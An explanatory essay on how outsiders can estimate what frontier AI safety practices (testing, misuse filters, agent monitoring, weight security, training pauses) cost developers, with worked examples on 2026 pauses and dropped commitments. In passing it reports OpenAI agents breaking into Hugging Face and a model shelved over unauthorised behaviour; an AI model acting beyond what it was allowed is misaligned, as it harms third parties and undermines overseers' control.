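# Estimating what AI safety practices cost a developer, using only outside evidence

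## What a safety practice can cost, and what outsiders can see of it

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each takes steps to reduce the harm its models might do, such as testing them before release or blocking requests for help with weapons. These safety practices take money, staff and time, and sometimes drive customers away. Developers rarely publish figures for any of this, so regulators, researchers and investors have to estimate them from outside evidence.

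Their first source is what developers publish about themselves. In September 2023 companies began to issue frontier safety policies, which set out the dangerous abilities they will look for in a model and what they will do if they find them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, compares twelve of these documents. All twelve contain safeguards for deployed models and some plan for oversight. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model (anyone who copies them has the model). Nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight for halting development. All twelve also provide for revisions, so their commitments describe what the companies currently intend.

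Developers use six main safety practices. In dangerous-capability tests, staff try to get real help from the model with tasks such as building a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Misuse filters are smaller programs that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Agent monitoring applies to models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. A second system reads their actions and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Weight security protects the model's weights from theft, and outside audits let a third party check the developer's claims. Sometimes the developer also delays a training run or a launch until its safeguards are ready.

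### Five kinds of cost

The private cost of a practice is what the developer itself gives up. The most obvious part is money, such as salaries, audit fees, and pay for contractors who rate a model's answers. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, roughly guessed the cost of InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human ratings to follow instructions. He put the whole effort at 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, but his figure does not separate wages from computing.

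The second kind is compute, the computing power a developer uses to train, test and run models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) improved a model's behaviour by placing 4,600 words of sample conversation before each request. The model has to process that text every time unless engineers find a way to avoid it.

Third, a safety practice can take time. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), an account of the company's October 2026 prospectus.

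A practice can also make the product worse. Leike recalls that OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses, and that rivals with fewer safeguards were more widely adopted. He adds that the products also differed in other ways, so this is only a correlation.

The last kind is lost sales. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic estimated 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) gives revenue for the period as $33.2 billion, so stricter enforcement would have put roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of sales at risk. Some of those customers may have broken commercial terms unrelated to safety, and others might have stayed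 and followed the rules.

These kinds overlap, so adding them up can count the same loss twice. Leike suggests converting lost quality into compute. If the safer model needs T% more compute to answer as well as the unsafe one, the loss is T%. A developer that always generates two answers and keeps the better one therefore has a loss of 100%. For a developer that generates four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike gives 40%, but counting only the extra answers, as in the first case, gives 30%, since the model would have produced one of the four anyway. The developer accepts either weaker answers or extra compute, so an estimate should include only one of them. Similarly, it should include either a delay or the sales the delay postpones, but not both.

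The bill for staff, time and compute can also misstate what a safety practice costs, because the relevant figure is the opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of those resources. Anthropic has promised Google at least $114.5 billion for computing capacity, most of it due whether or not Anthropic uses the machines, according to The Indian Express. An hour of testing on those machines adds nothing to the bill, but it still costs whatever customers would have paid for that hour if they are waiting for capacity, and next to nothing if the machines would have stood idle.

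A cost estimate also depends on how much of a practice it covers. Suppose a developer spends $4 million building a set of dangerous-capability tests and $500,000 each time it runs them. After three models, the total cost is $5.5 million and the average is about $1.8 million per model, but the marginal cost of testing one more is only $500,000. A company should consider the total when deciding whether to test at all, and the marginal cost when deciding whether to test a fourth model. Real practices often combine a large fixed cost with a smaller cost per model. Leike, for example, judged that most of the cost of developing InstructGPT did not depend on the model's size.

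These are all costs to the developer, which can differ from the cost to society. When a developer cuts off a customer who then buys the same service from a rival, the developer loses the whole sale, but the economy loses almost nothing. A filter that stops a cyberattack may save the intended victims a lot of money while saving nothing for the developer that pays for it.

### The basic formula

All five kinds come together in one subtraction:

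Cost of a practice = expected profit without it − expected profit with it

"Expected" means an average over possible futures, each weighted by its probability. A hypothetical developer is considering a misuse filter that would cost $6 million a year to run and turn away $20 million of sales. The developer estimates that the filter would cut from 5% to 1% the chance of an incident that would cost it $400 million.

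| $ million a year | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 980 |
| Ordinary spending | 800 | 806 |
| Expected loss from incidents | 20 | 4 |
| Expected profit | 180 | 170 |

The filter costs $10 million. That is more than the $6 million in the accounts and less than the $26 million that a critic would get by adding the lost sales and leaving out the incidents. If an incident would cost $1 billion instead, the expected profits become $150 million and $164 million, and the filter earns the company $14 million. (The example also assumes that serving the lost customers would have cost nothing; in reality the developer saves some compute when it turns them away.)

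Cost can also be measured in units other than profit. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives speed as one option, so a safety measure might cost as much as slowing all of a developer's staff and compute by 20%. That unit suits a company that cares more about its position relative to competitors than about this year's earnings. The subtraction is the same in either unit.

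An outsider can see neither term in the formula. If the developer adopted the practice, an estimate of its profit without the practice depends on an assumption about what it would have done instead, and that assumption can change the answer a great deal. The other term is the profit the developer expected with the practice when it made the decision, but its accounts show only how the whole business actually did later.

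The cost of a month's delay in Anthropic's training is the extra profit the new model would have earned by arriving a month sooner, plus the loss of any customers who left for good, minus the expected loss from a theft that the new protections prevented. An outsider could easily go wrong by using a month's revenue instead, because Anthropic kept selling its older models during the delay. That revenue averaged $5.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, based on the quarterly total of $16.8 billion cited by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Neither NDTV nor The Indian Express reports a figure for the delay's cost.

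Anthropic has better data than outsiders, but it still has to estimate these costs and may well have no good figure either. A developer can switch a filter off for a random sample of users and compare their spending with that of other users, but it can't test a delay this way because it can't launch the same model in both June and July. It also has little history from which to estimate the chance of a rare disaster or a rival's response. Anthropic itself said it was uncertain how enforcement against rule-breaking customers would affect its revenue and growth, The Indian Express reports. It also told investors that it makes judgement calls on whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

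### The safety tax

Writers on AI safety often combine these costs into one quantity, the alignment tax or safety tax, which is the extra cost of making an AI system safe rather than leaving it unsafe. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and its popularity to the researcher Paul Christiano. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *alignment tax* lists a 2017 article by Yudkowsky whose title puts the cost in terms of development time. The entry also credits Christiano with distinguishing two responses in a talk dated 2020, which are to find ways to get developers to pay the tax or to do research that lowers it.

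Askell and colleagues measured this by giving language models standard tests with and without their long prompt of polite, accurate conversations. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). On two tests of writing Python code, the small models did worse with the prompt, while the two largest did noticeably better, which the researchers count as a bonus. On Lambada, a language test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, though changes in formatting moved the scores by much more. The comparison is clean because the two conditions differ so little. But prompting is about the cheapest safety practice there is, and the researchers warn that more intensive methods may well reduce performance.

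Askell and colleagues used "tax" to mean only test performance, though other writers had already found one number too coarse. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separated how well a system performs, what it costs and when it arrives. Leike later divided the tax in much the same way, into performance, development effort and time to deployment. A slow practice and an expensive one may have the same tax rate but hurt different companies, because a firm with plenty of cash and a close rival would rather spend money than lose time.

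How much a percentage tax costs also depends on what it is a percentage of. Leike imagines safety research done by AI systems that would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax. A 1,000% tax on that work would bring the total to only 11% of the budget. But he thinks even a 10% tax on the product itself might be prohibitive in a market where customers can switch suppliers easily. A single percentage also doesn't show whether the developer pays once or on every request, or how many customers leave.

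### What leaves a trace

Outsiders work from a handful of public traces, and each of them bears on some kinds of cost and hardly at all on others.

| Trace | Costs it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy texts and their revisions | Time, and any cost heavy enough to make a company drop a promise | Companies revise texts for many reasons |
| Model behaviour: refusals, speed, test scores | Quality and compute | Outsiders rarely get the same model without its safeguards |
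| Company filings | Money and compute, sometimes time and sales | Totals seldom separate safety from other work |
| Job advertisements and staff profiles | Money | Titles are a poor guide to what people do |
| Prices of models | Compute | A price also contains profit and strategy |
| Share prices | All five together, as investors judge them | Other news moves the price at the same time |

Outsiders can learn much more from filings now that Anthropic has published its prospectus. The document runs to 335 pages, nearly a third of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But The Indian Express reports the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 as a single total, without showing how much went to testing or filters.

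Anthropic's share price is even newer. The company sold its shares at $83 and expected trading to begin on 19 November 2026, and EconoTimes reports that they opened 34% higher. Nobody could pick out the effect of one safety practice in a movement of that size. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. Such a discount would reflect every sacrifice they expect Anthropic to make, so outsiders couldn't separate the cost of a filter from the cost of a delay.

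Lost sales are the hardest cost for outsiders to see. A customer who gives up after a refusal doesn't report it, and the share of revenue that comes from rule-breakers is public only because Anthropic chose, or felt obliged, to disclose it in a prospectus.

### Why the figure matters

A practice that costs a developer little may spread without a law requiring it. Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford significant safety costs unless someone enforces the same standard on all of them. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has similarly warned investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt measures like its own. So an estimate of private cost helps a legislator decide which practices to require.

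Cost alone does not determine which safety measures a developer adopts. Redwood Research describes developers with a limited safety budget, which pick the measures that reduce risk most per unit of cost. The marginal cost of each measure is a good guide to what these developers will do. But a developer that acts under pressure from regulators, its own staff or the public will choose what satisfies those people. It may then adopt a costly measure that outsiders can easily check instead of a cheap one that they cannot see.

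Developers also have reasons to distort their cost estimates. A company that opposes a bill gains from overstating the cost of compliance, and one that wants credit for its principles gains from overstating its sacrifices. With investors, the incentive is mostly to understate costs, and thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. But the prospectus also has a risk section, where lawyers have strong reasons to list anything that might go wrong, including the chance that safety measures slow the company down. A developer may also call a practice cheap because it has already adopted it and wants the law to require it of rivals that haven't.

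## The baseline: what the practice is compared with

To estimate a developer's profit without a safety practice, an analyst first has to choose a baseline, which is what the developer is assumed to do instead. The four obvious choices are that the developer does nothing of the kind, does what the law requires, does what its rivals do, or does whatever commercial reasons alone would justify.

Suppose a developer spends six weeks testing each new model for dangerous abilities before launch, and each week costs it $10 million in staff, compute and delayed sales. The law requires about one week of testing, and rivals test for four weeks. The developer would test for three weeks even if it cared only about profit, because large customers ask for the results and a public failure would hurt sales.

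| Baseline | Testing in the baseline | Cost of the six weeks | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | none | $60 million | What does testing take from the developer in total? |
| The law | 1 week | $50 million | What does the developer do beyond its legal duty? |
| Rivals | 4 weeks | $20 million | How far does testing put it at a disadvantage? |
| Commercial reasons alone | 3 weeks | $30 million | What does it give up for the sake of safety? |

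A company that wants credit for its caution can truthfully cite a cost of $60 million while a critic truthfully cites $20 million, because they use different baselines. Real testing costs probably vary just as much with the baseline. The blogger thezvi remarks in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major developers already test their models before release and that it would be insane not to. If he is right, basic testing adds almost nothing to a developer's costs when the baseline is what its rivals do or what its own commercial interest would require, and only the more thorough testing counts as a sacrifice.

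Outsiders can read a law and often find out what rivals do. The commercial baseline is much harder to determine, because it depends on what a company's managers would have chosen if they had different motives.

### How US regulators set a baseline

US federal agencies face the same problem whenever they estimate what a regulation will cost. They follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB revised the circular in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to restore the 2003 version.

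Under the 2003 text, an agency first describes how the world would probably look without the new rule. Because this is a forecast, the agency can use today's conditions only if they are likely to last. It must allow for changes in the market, upcoming rules and how well firms comply with existing ones. It then describes the world with the new rule and measures the difference. If a rule requires ten companies to each run a $5 million test, and seven would have run it anyway, the rule costs $15 million.

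OMB also tells agencies to consider several baselines when more than one is reasonable and the choice makes a big difference. When a regulation mostly repeats what a statute already requires, the agency should compare it with the world before the statute. Otherwise Congress could impose a large cost that never appeared in any agency's estimate.

An outsider estimating a developer's private cost can follow the steps in Circular A-4, although the circular does not bind state governments and agencies use it to estimate costs to society rather than to one company.

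### When a law requires what a company already does

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has many of the same requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Several developers had been publishing safety policies for years before either law.

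Suppose one of those developers already spent $3 million a year on this work, and SB 53 added $200,000 of paperwork and legal review. The law costs that developer $200,000 a year, but the practice still costs it about $3 million because the same people are doing the same work. A rival that had done none of this work would have to spend the full $3.2 million. An analyst who used the legal baseline uncritically would conclude that the first developer's safety work became almost free when the law took effect.

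A legislator deciding whether to pass the bill needs the added cost of the law, while anyone asking whether the practice could last without a law needs the cost of the practice.

A law that requires only what a developer already does can still cost something, because the developer loses the freedom to stop doing it. If there was a 20% chance that the developer would have dropped its $3 million programme next year, a law that rules this out has an expected cost of $600,000. SB 53 leaves most of that freedom in place, because a developer may revise its framework as long as it publishes and explains the change.

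Two of Anthropic's documents can help outsiders estimate the legal baseline. According to thezvi, the company wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that developers will write one document for the law and another for what they actually intend to do. The compliance framework shows roughly what Anthropic thinks the law requires, and promises that appear only in the Responsible Scaling Policy are probably voluntary. This is a rough guide, since a cautious lawyer might promise more than the law requires or word a duty as narrowly as possible.

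The order of the laws also affects how much each one seems to cost. The RAISE Act adds little cost for a developer that already complies with SB 53, since the developer mainly has to register in New York and report incidents faster. If New York had acted first, California's law would have seemed to add little instead. The two added costs can be summed, but neither alone is the cost of being open about safety.

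### Acting alone and acting together

The rivals baseline uses competitors' behavior to set the number of weeks of testing or delay to compare with, but leaves out its effect on the cost of each week. When one developer delays a model, some of its customers buy a better model from a competitor, which they could not do if every developer delayed. A developer that delays alone therefore bears the cost it would bear in a joint delay, plus the lost profit from customers who leave.

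Both Anthropic and OpenAI have acted alone while asking for joint rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2026 that the whole industry should coordinate on shared safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), but his company paused some of its training without waiting for the others. In November, Anthropic's chief executive asked Congress to limit the speed of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but he doesn't give a total.

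Amodei's proposals contain one rough sign of how much the difference matters. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Amodei's outline for legislation proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. So he supports a wait four to six times as long if rivals have to wait too. That fits the idea that waiting alone is expensive, but it doesn't prove it. Amodei called the 14 days an experiment that may grow longer, so he may simply be starting small.

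A joint rule also has to cover the right rivals. Amodei writes that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A US law that delayed every American model by six weeks would not set any American company back relative to the others, and they would probably keep their lead over Chinese developers. If the delays added up to a year, customers might start switching to Chinese models.

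Within those limits, a joint delay could raise profits. If all the developers put off an expensive training run, each keeps its cash for longer and none falls behind the others. That is why competition authorities might be suspicious of such an agreement.

Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it because job candidates and customers value it. If this happens, the cost to the first company falls as others adopt the practice, and an estimate based on the first few months will be too high.

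### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 covered several measures with different costs. The main one was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. This may be the same delay that the company's October prospectus put at more than a month. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes it as a delay to the release of the latest model, but StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces Amodei's own words, which concern the training of the next one. The difference matters a great deal for an estimate, because a model that has not begun pretraining in November would not be on sale in December anyway. Any lost sales would come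 later, around the date when it would have launched.

Anthropic also held back finished models. Johnson quotes Amodei as accepting "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment" because the company's misuse filters were not yet good enough. Such delays can reduce sales immediately. But Anthropic kept releasing updates to its best existing models during these months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. IANS dates two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to 9 November. Customers could still buy a recent Claude model instead of a rival's product, so Anthropic probably lost much less than the full sales of the models it held back.

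The 14-day wait sets Anthropic's research back by a little over a day if the new model would make that research 10% faster than the old one does. A generous upper figure can be drawn from the work of METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of help from AI. If one new model supplied that entire doubling, the company would lose seven days of research at the new speed. One model is unlikely to add as much as a year's worth of models, so the true figure is probably nearer one day than seven. On the same assumptions, a 90-day wait would set research back by 8 to 45 days.

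In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, but again gave no figure.

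The choice of baseline matters even more here than for Anthropic. A month before the pause, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Any business would have stopped to repair its systems after that, if only to avoid lawsuits and keep its customers, so much of the two weeks belongs in the commercial baseline. Some may also belong in the legal baseline. OpenAI's safety policy calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of ability, and the company had early evidence that its Astra model might be at that level. If that policy is also OpenAI's published framework under SB 53, the law requires the company to follow it.

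OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. The company said it had to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. The cost of shelving it is the profit GPT-6.1 would have added to that of the models already on sale, until something better replaced it. The cost doesn't include the money for training, which OpenAI had already spent. On the commercial baseline, the lost profit could be small, because few businesses want to buy an AI agent that does things they haven't authorised.

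### What Anthropic's six weeks might cost

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $7.7 billion every six weeks, but its current models stay on sale during the delay, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic risks losing the extra revenue from the new model and some existing customers, and it risks delaying later models. None of the assumptions below comes from Anthropic. The baseline is no delay, with rivals carrying on as planned.

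| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in the launch date | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Extra revenue from the new model | 10% | 40% |
| Share of the held-up sales that never returns | 25% | 100% |
| Existing sales that move to rivals | none | 2% for one year |
| Running costs saved per dollar of lost sales | 60 cents | 20 cents |
| Slip passed on to the following model | none | 3 weeks |

In the low case, the new model would have brought in $770 million during the six weeks. Three-quarters of that is only postponed, because some customers save up their work for the new model and the model stays on sale for longer. At an interest rate of 10% a year, waiting six weeks for the profit on those sales costs about $3 million. The other quarter, about $190 million, is lost, but Anthropic avoids running costs equal to 60% of it, so the lost profit is $77 million. The low figure is therefore about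 $80 million.

In the high case, Anthropic permanently loses the $3.1 billion in revenue that the new model would have brought in. It saves only 20% of that amount in running costs, because most of its computing bill is fixed, so the net loss is $2.5 billion. Customers who move to rivals reduce sales by a further $1.3 billion over the year, a loss of $1.1 billion after savings. The following model also arrives three weeks late, which costs $1.2 billion. The total is about $4.8 billion, sixty times the low estimate.

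Some evidence supports each column. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported unease among startups after the two companies promised to slow down. This supports counting some lost customers, although an uneasy customer may well stay. Anthropic's models help with its research, so a late model also starts helping late, which supports the three-week knock-on delay. But IANS reports that smaller research projects are continuing, so the company may make up some of the time.

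Neither column includes the price of the training run, which Anthropic will still pay, but later. Both also omit the work of the more than 100 technical staff it is moving to safety projects, which would add to the cost. The revenue figure may be out of date by the time the model launches. Anthropic took in more in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year, and if its revenue doubles again before the launch, both estimates will double too.

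The estimates also leave out the benefit of better protection against theft. If the delay cut the chance of a $10 billion theft by one percentage point, it would save Anthropic $100 million on average. That would turn the low figure into a small gain and hardly change the high one.

If every rival also delayed by six weeks, the $1.1 billion loss from departing customers would disappear. More of the held-up sales would also return, because customers couldn't buy a newer model elsewhere in the meantime. If half of those sales returned, the high figure would fall to about $1.8 billion. On these assumptions, more than half of the high figure comes from being the only developer to delay.

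The other baselines change the number of weeks to count. SB 53 does not set a standard for how well a developer must guard its weights, so the delay costs about the same compared with the law as compared with nothing. If Anthropic's rivals typically pause for two weeks, as OpenAI did, only four weeks are extra, and the range falls to between $53 million and $3.2 billion. If Anthropic would have waited four weeks for purely commercial reasons, to protect a valuable model from thieves, the remaining two weeks cost between $27 million and $1.6 billion. (These figures assume that every week costs the same, but the later weeks of a delay may well cost more, as rivals pull further ahead.)

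### Can anyone know the baseline?

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had begun training in November, and it might not have begun then anyway. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training regardless. If so, the delay did not set Anthropic back. Another reader, RogerDearnaley, argued that OpenAI had been forced to slow down by about the same amount that autumn. In that case, Anthropic would have lost little ground to its main rival, though it may have lost more to Google DeepMind. Constantin notes that one day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model.

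A serious objection to any single cost figure is that an analyst can pick the baseline that gives the desired answer, and no later event will prove the choice wrong. Even Anthropic's managers may not know what the company would have done without the practice, since plans for a training run change for many reasons.

The range can still rule out some claims. A loss of six weeks of revenue would require assumptions well beyond those in the high column. The delay could have cost Anthropic nothing only if training would have started in January anyway, or if the protection against theft made up for the lost revenue. Even the high figure is only about 7% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so a single delay like this probably wouldn't ruin the company. But that figure isn't a strict upper bound, because the loss would soon pass $4.8 billion if Anthropic permanently lost a tenth of its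 customers because of the delay.

The range also shows which facts are worth looking for. The two columns differ fourfold in how much extra revenue a new model brings, and fourfold in the share of delayed revenue that is lost for good. Anthropic's sales before and after earlier launches would narrow down the first figure, and the sales lost in earlier delays would help with the second. The interest on postponed sales hardly affects the estimate.

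Someone inside the company could check Archimedes' suspicion by looking at the training schedule. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models, but that access may not include its training schedules. According to thezvi, developers have not given evaluators everything "employee-like access" implies, partly to protect their intellectual property.

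## What dropped commitments reveal

When a developer drops a safety promise, outsiders can estimate a bound on what keeping it would have cost, though not the exact amount, even if the company never publishes a figure. Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference because it relies on what people choose instead of what they say.

### The keep-or-drop inequality

Suppose a practice costs the developer c, counting money, compute, time, quality and lost sales. It brings a private benefit b, such as fewer incidents and customers who prefer a careful supplier. Dropping it would bring a penalty r, which might include fines, bad press and resignations. A developer that weighs these things keeps the practice when

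b + r ≥ c

and drops it when

c > b + r

The misuse filter from the first section cost $26 million a year in running costs and lost sales, and saved $16 million in expected losses from incidents. If removing it would also cost the developer $12 million in bad publicity, b + r is $28 million and the developer keeps the filter. An outsider who knew b and r would then learn only that the filter cost at most $28 million. If the bad publicity would cost $7 million instead, b + r is $23 million and the developer removes the filter. The outsider would then learn only that it cost more than $23 million.

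The private cost, as defined in the first section, is c − b, which is $10 million here. So a practice's private cost is above r if the developer dropped it and at most r if it survives.

All these amounts are what the developer expects when it makes the decision. A manager who wrongly expects customers to leave may drop a practice that actually costs little. Money already spent doesn't count, so a company that stops running a set of tests has shown only that it expected the next run to cost more than it was worth.

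The inference holds only if the developer made its decision by weighing the cost against the benefit and the penalty, could have continued at some price, and really stopped instead of doing the same job in another way. The outsider also needs figures for b and r as the developer saw them. Without those figures, a dropped promise shows only that the cost was above some unknown amount.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

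Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). The October 2024 revision kept this commitment, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

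The policy gives a competitive reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

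No pause was under way, so dropping the pledge spared Anthropic only the chance of a future one. The cost of the pledge was roughly the probability of a pause multiplied by the cost of the pause. If Anthropic had put the probability at 20% and the combined value of b and r at $200 million, dropping the pledge would show that it expected a pause to cost more than $1 billion. With a probability of 50%, the bound falls to $400 million. Anthropic has published none of these numbers. The old pledge also set no limit on how long a pause could last, so Anthropic's managers may have had a very long one in mind.

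The new policy is better evidence of which part of the cost mattered. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In both cases it would lose few customers to less careful rivals. So Anthropic was apparently willing to promise a delay only when rivals could not exploit it. This fits the earlier estimate, in which acting alone accounted for more than half of the high figure for a six-week delay. But Anthropic may also expect the remaining promises to cost little because they will rarely apply.

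Nine months later, the company delayed its next model by at least six weeks anyway. It had dropped its open-ended commitment to pause, but evidently still thought one pause of its own choosing was worth the cost.

### OpenAI's fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to this. It got far less in the quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after its two leaders resigned. The company did not publish a revised commitment or respond to Kahn's questions.

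According to Tech Brew's summary of a later New Yorker investigation, the team's share was around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. How far that fell short of the promised 20% depends on how the 20% was meant to be counted. One of Kahn's sources, who suggested several interpretations, said OpenAI never told the team which it would use.

| Reading of the promise | Due in the first year | Shortfall if the team got 1–2% |
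|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 18–19 points |
| 5% a year for four years | 5% | 3–4 points |
| 1–2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1–2% | none |

The table assumes that both percentages refer to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the New Yorker's figure refers to a later, larger total, the shortfall is smaller. For example, 2% of a stock that had quadrupled would equal 8% of the original. The last reading is also hard to defend because OpenAI closed the team long before the fourth year.

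The refusals are better evidence of marginal cost than of total cost. Each time managers turned down a request, they apparently judged that the chips' other uses were worth more than the safety research plus avoiding any penalty for refusing. They apparently judged the opposite about the 1–2% that the team did receive. The report about old hardware is consistent with this, because OpenAI gave up less by lending its least useful chips.

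But r was probably small at the time. OpenAI had made the promise publicly but did not publish its quarterly compute budget, so it could fall short without outsiders noticing. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested shares if they criticised it. (Sam Altman said that he had not known of the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it.) Such agreements make a broken promise less likely to become public and so reduce the expected penalty. When b and r are both low, even a modest cost is enough to make a developer drop a practice, so the lower bound on that cost is also low.

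Internal politics may explain part of the shortfall. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, voted to remove Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Quarterly compute figures for every research team would help to settle this, because the likely cause is the cost of compute if all long-term research lost chips that winter, and politics if only Sutskever's team did.

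### A clause about rivals, and a late report

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, on 15 April 2025. It announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may now adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI still will not release a model with "High" dangerous abilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, but the new clause lets it accept weaker safeguards as sufficient. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

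OpenAI's stated reason for the revision is that a rival's model without safeguards would raise overall risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. The Decoder notes that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

By adding the clause, OpenAI gained an option but did not yet drop anything. The inequality therefore shows only that OpenAI valued the freedom to weaken its safeguards more than it feared criticism for claiming that freedom. Even using the clause would reveal little about cost. A rival's unprotected model would make OpenAI's safeguards more expensive, because customers annoyed by refusals could leave, but also less useful, because criminals could use the rival's model. If OpenAI then relaxed a filter, an outsider could not tell whether c had risen or b had fallen.

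Google's case concerns timing. It had promised the US government in July 2023, and other governments at a summit in 2024, that it would report publicly on its new models. Fortune (2025) reported that in late March 2025 Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without the usual safety report, or model card. The campaign group PauseAI says Google published the model card on 16 April and added a mention of outside testers on 28 April. According to Fortune, the card was six pages long, and Google promised a more detailed report once the final version of the model was fully available. Google published a longer report in late June.

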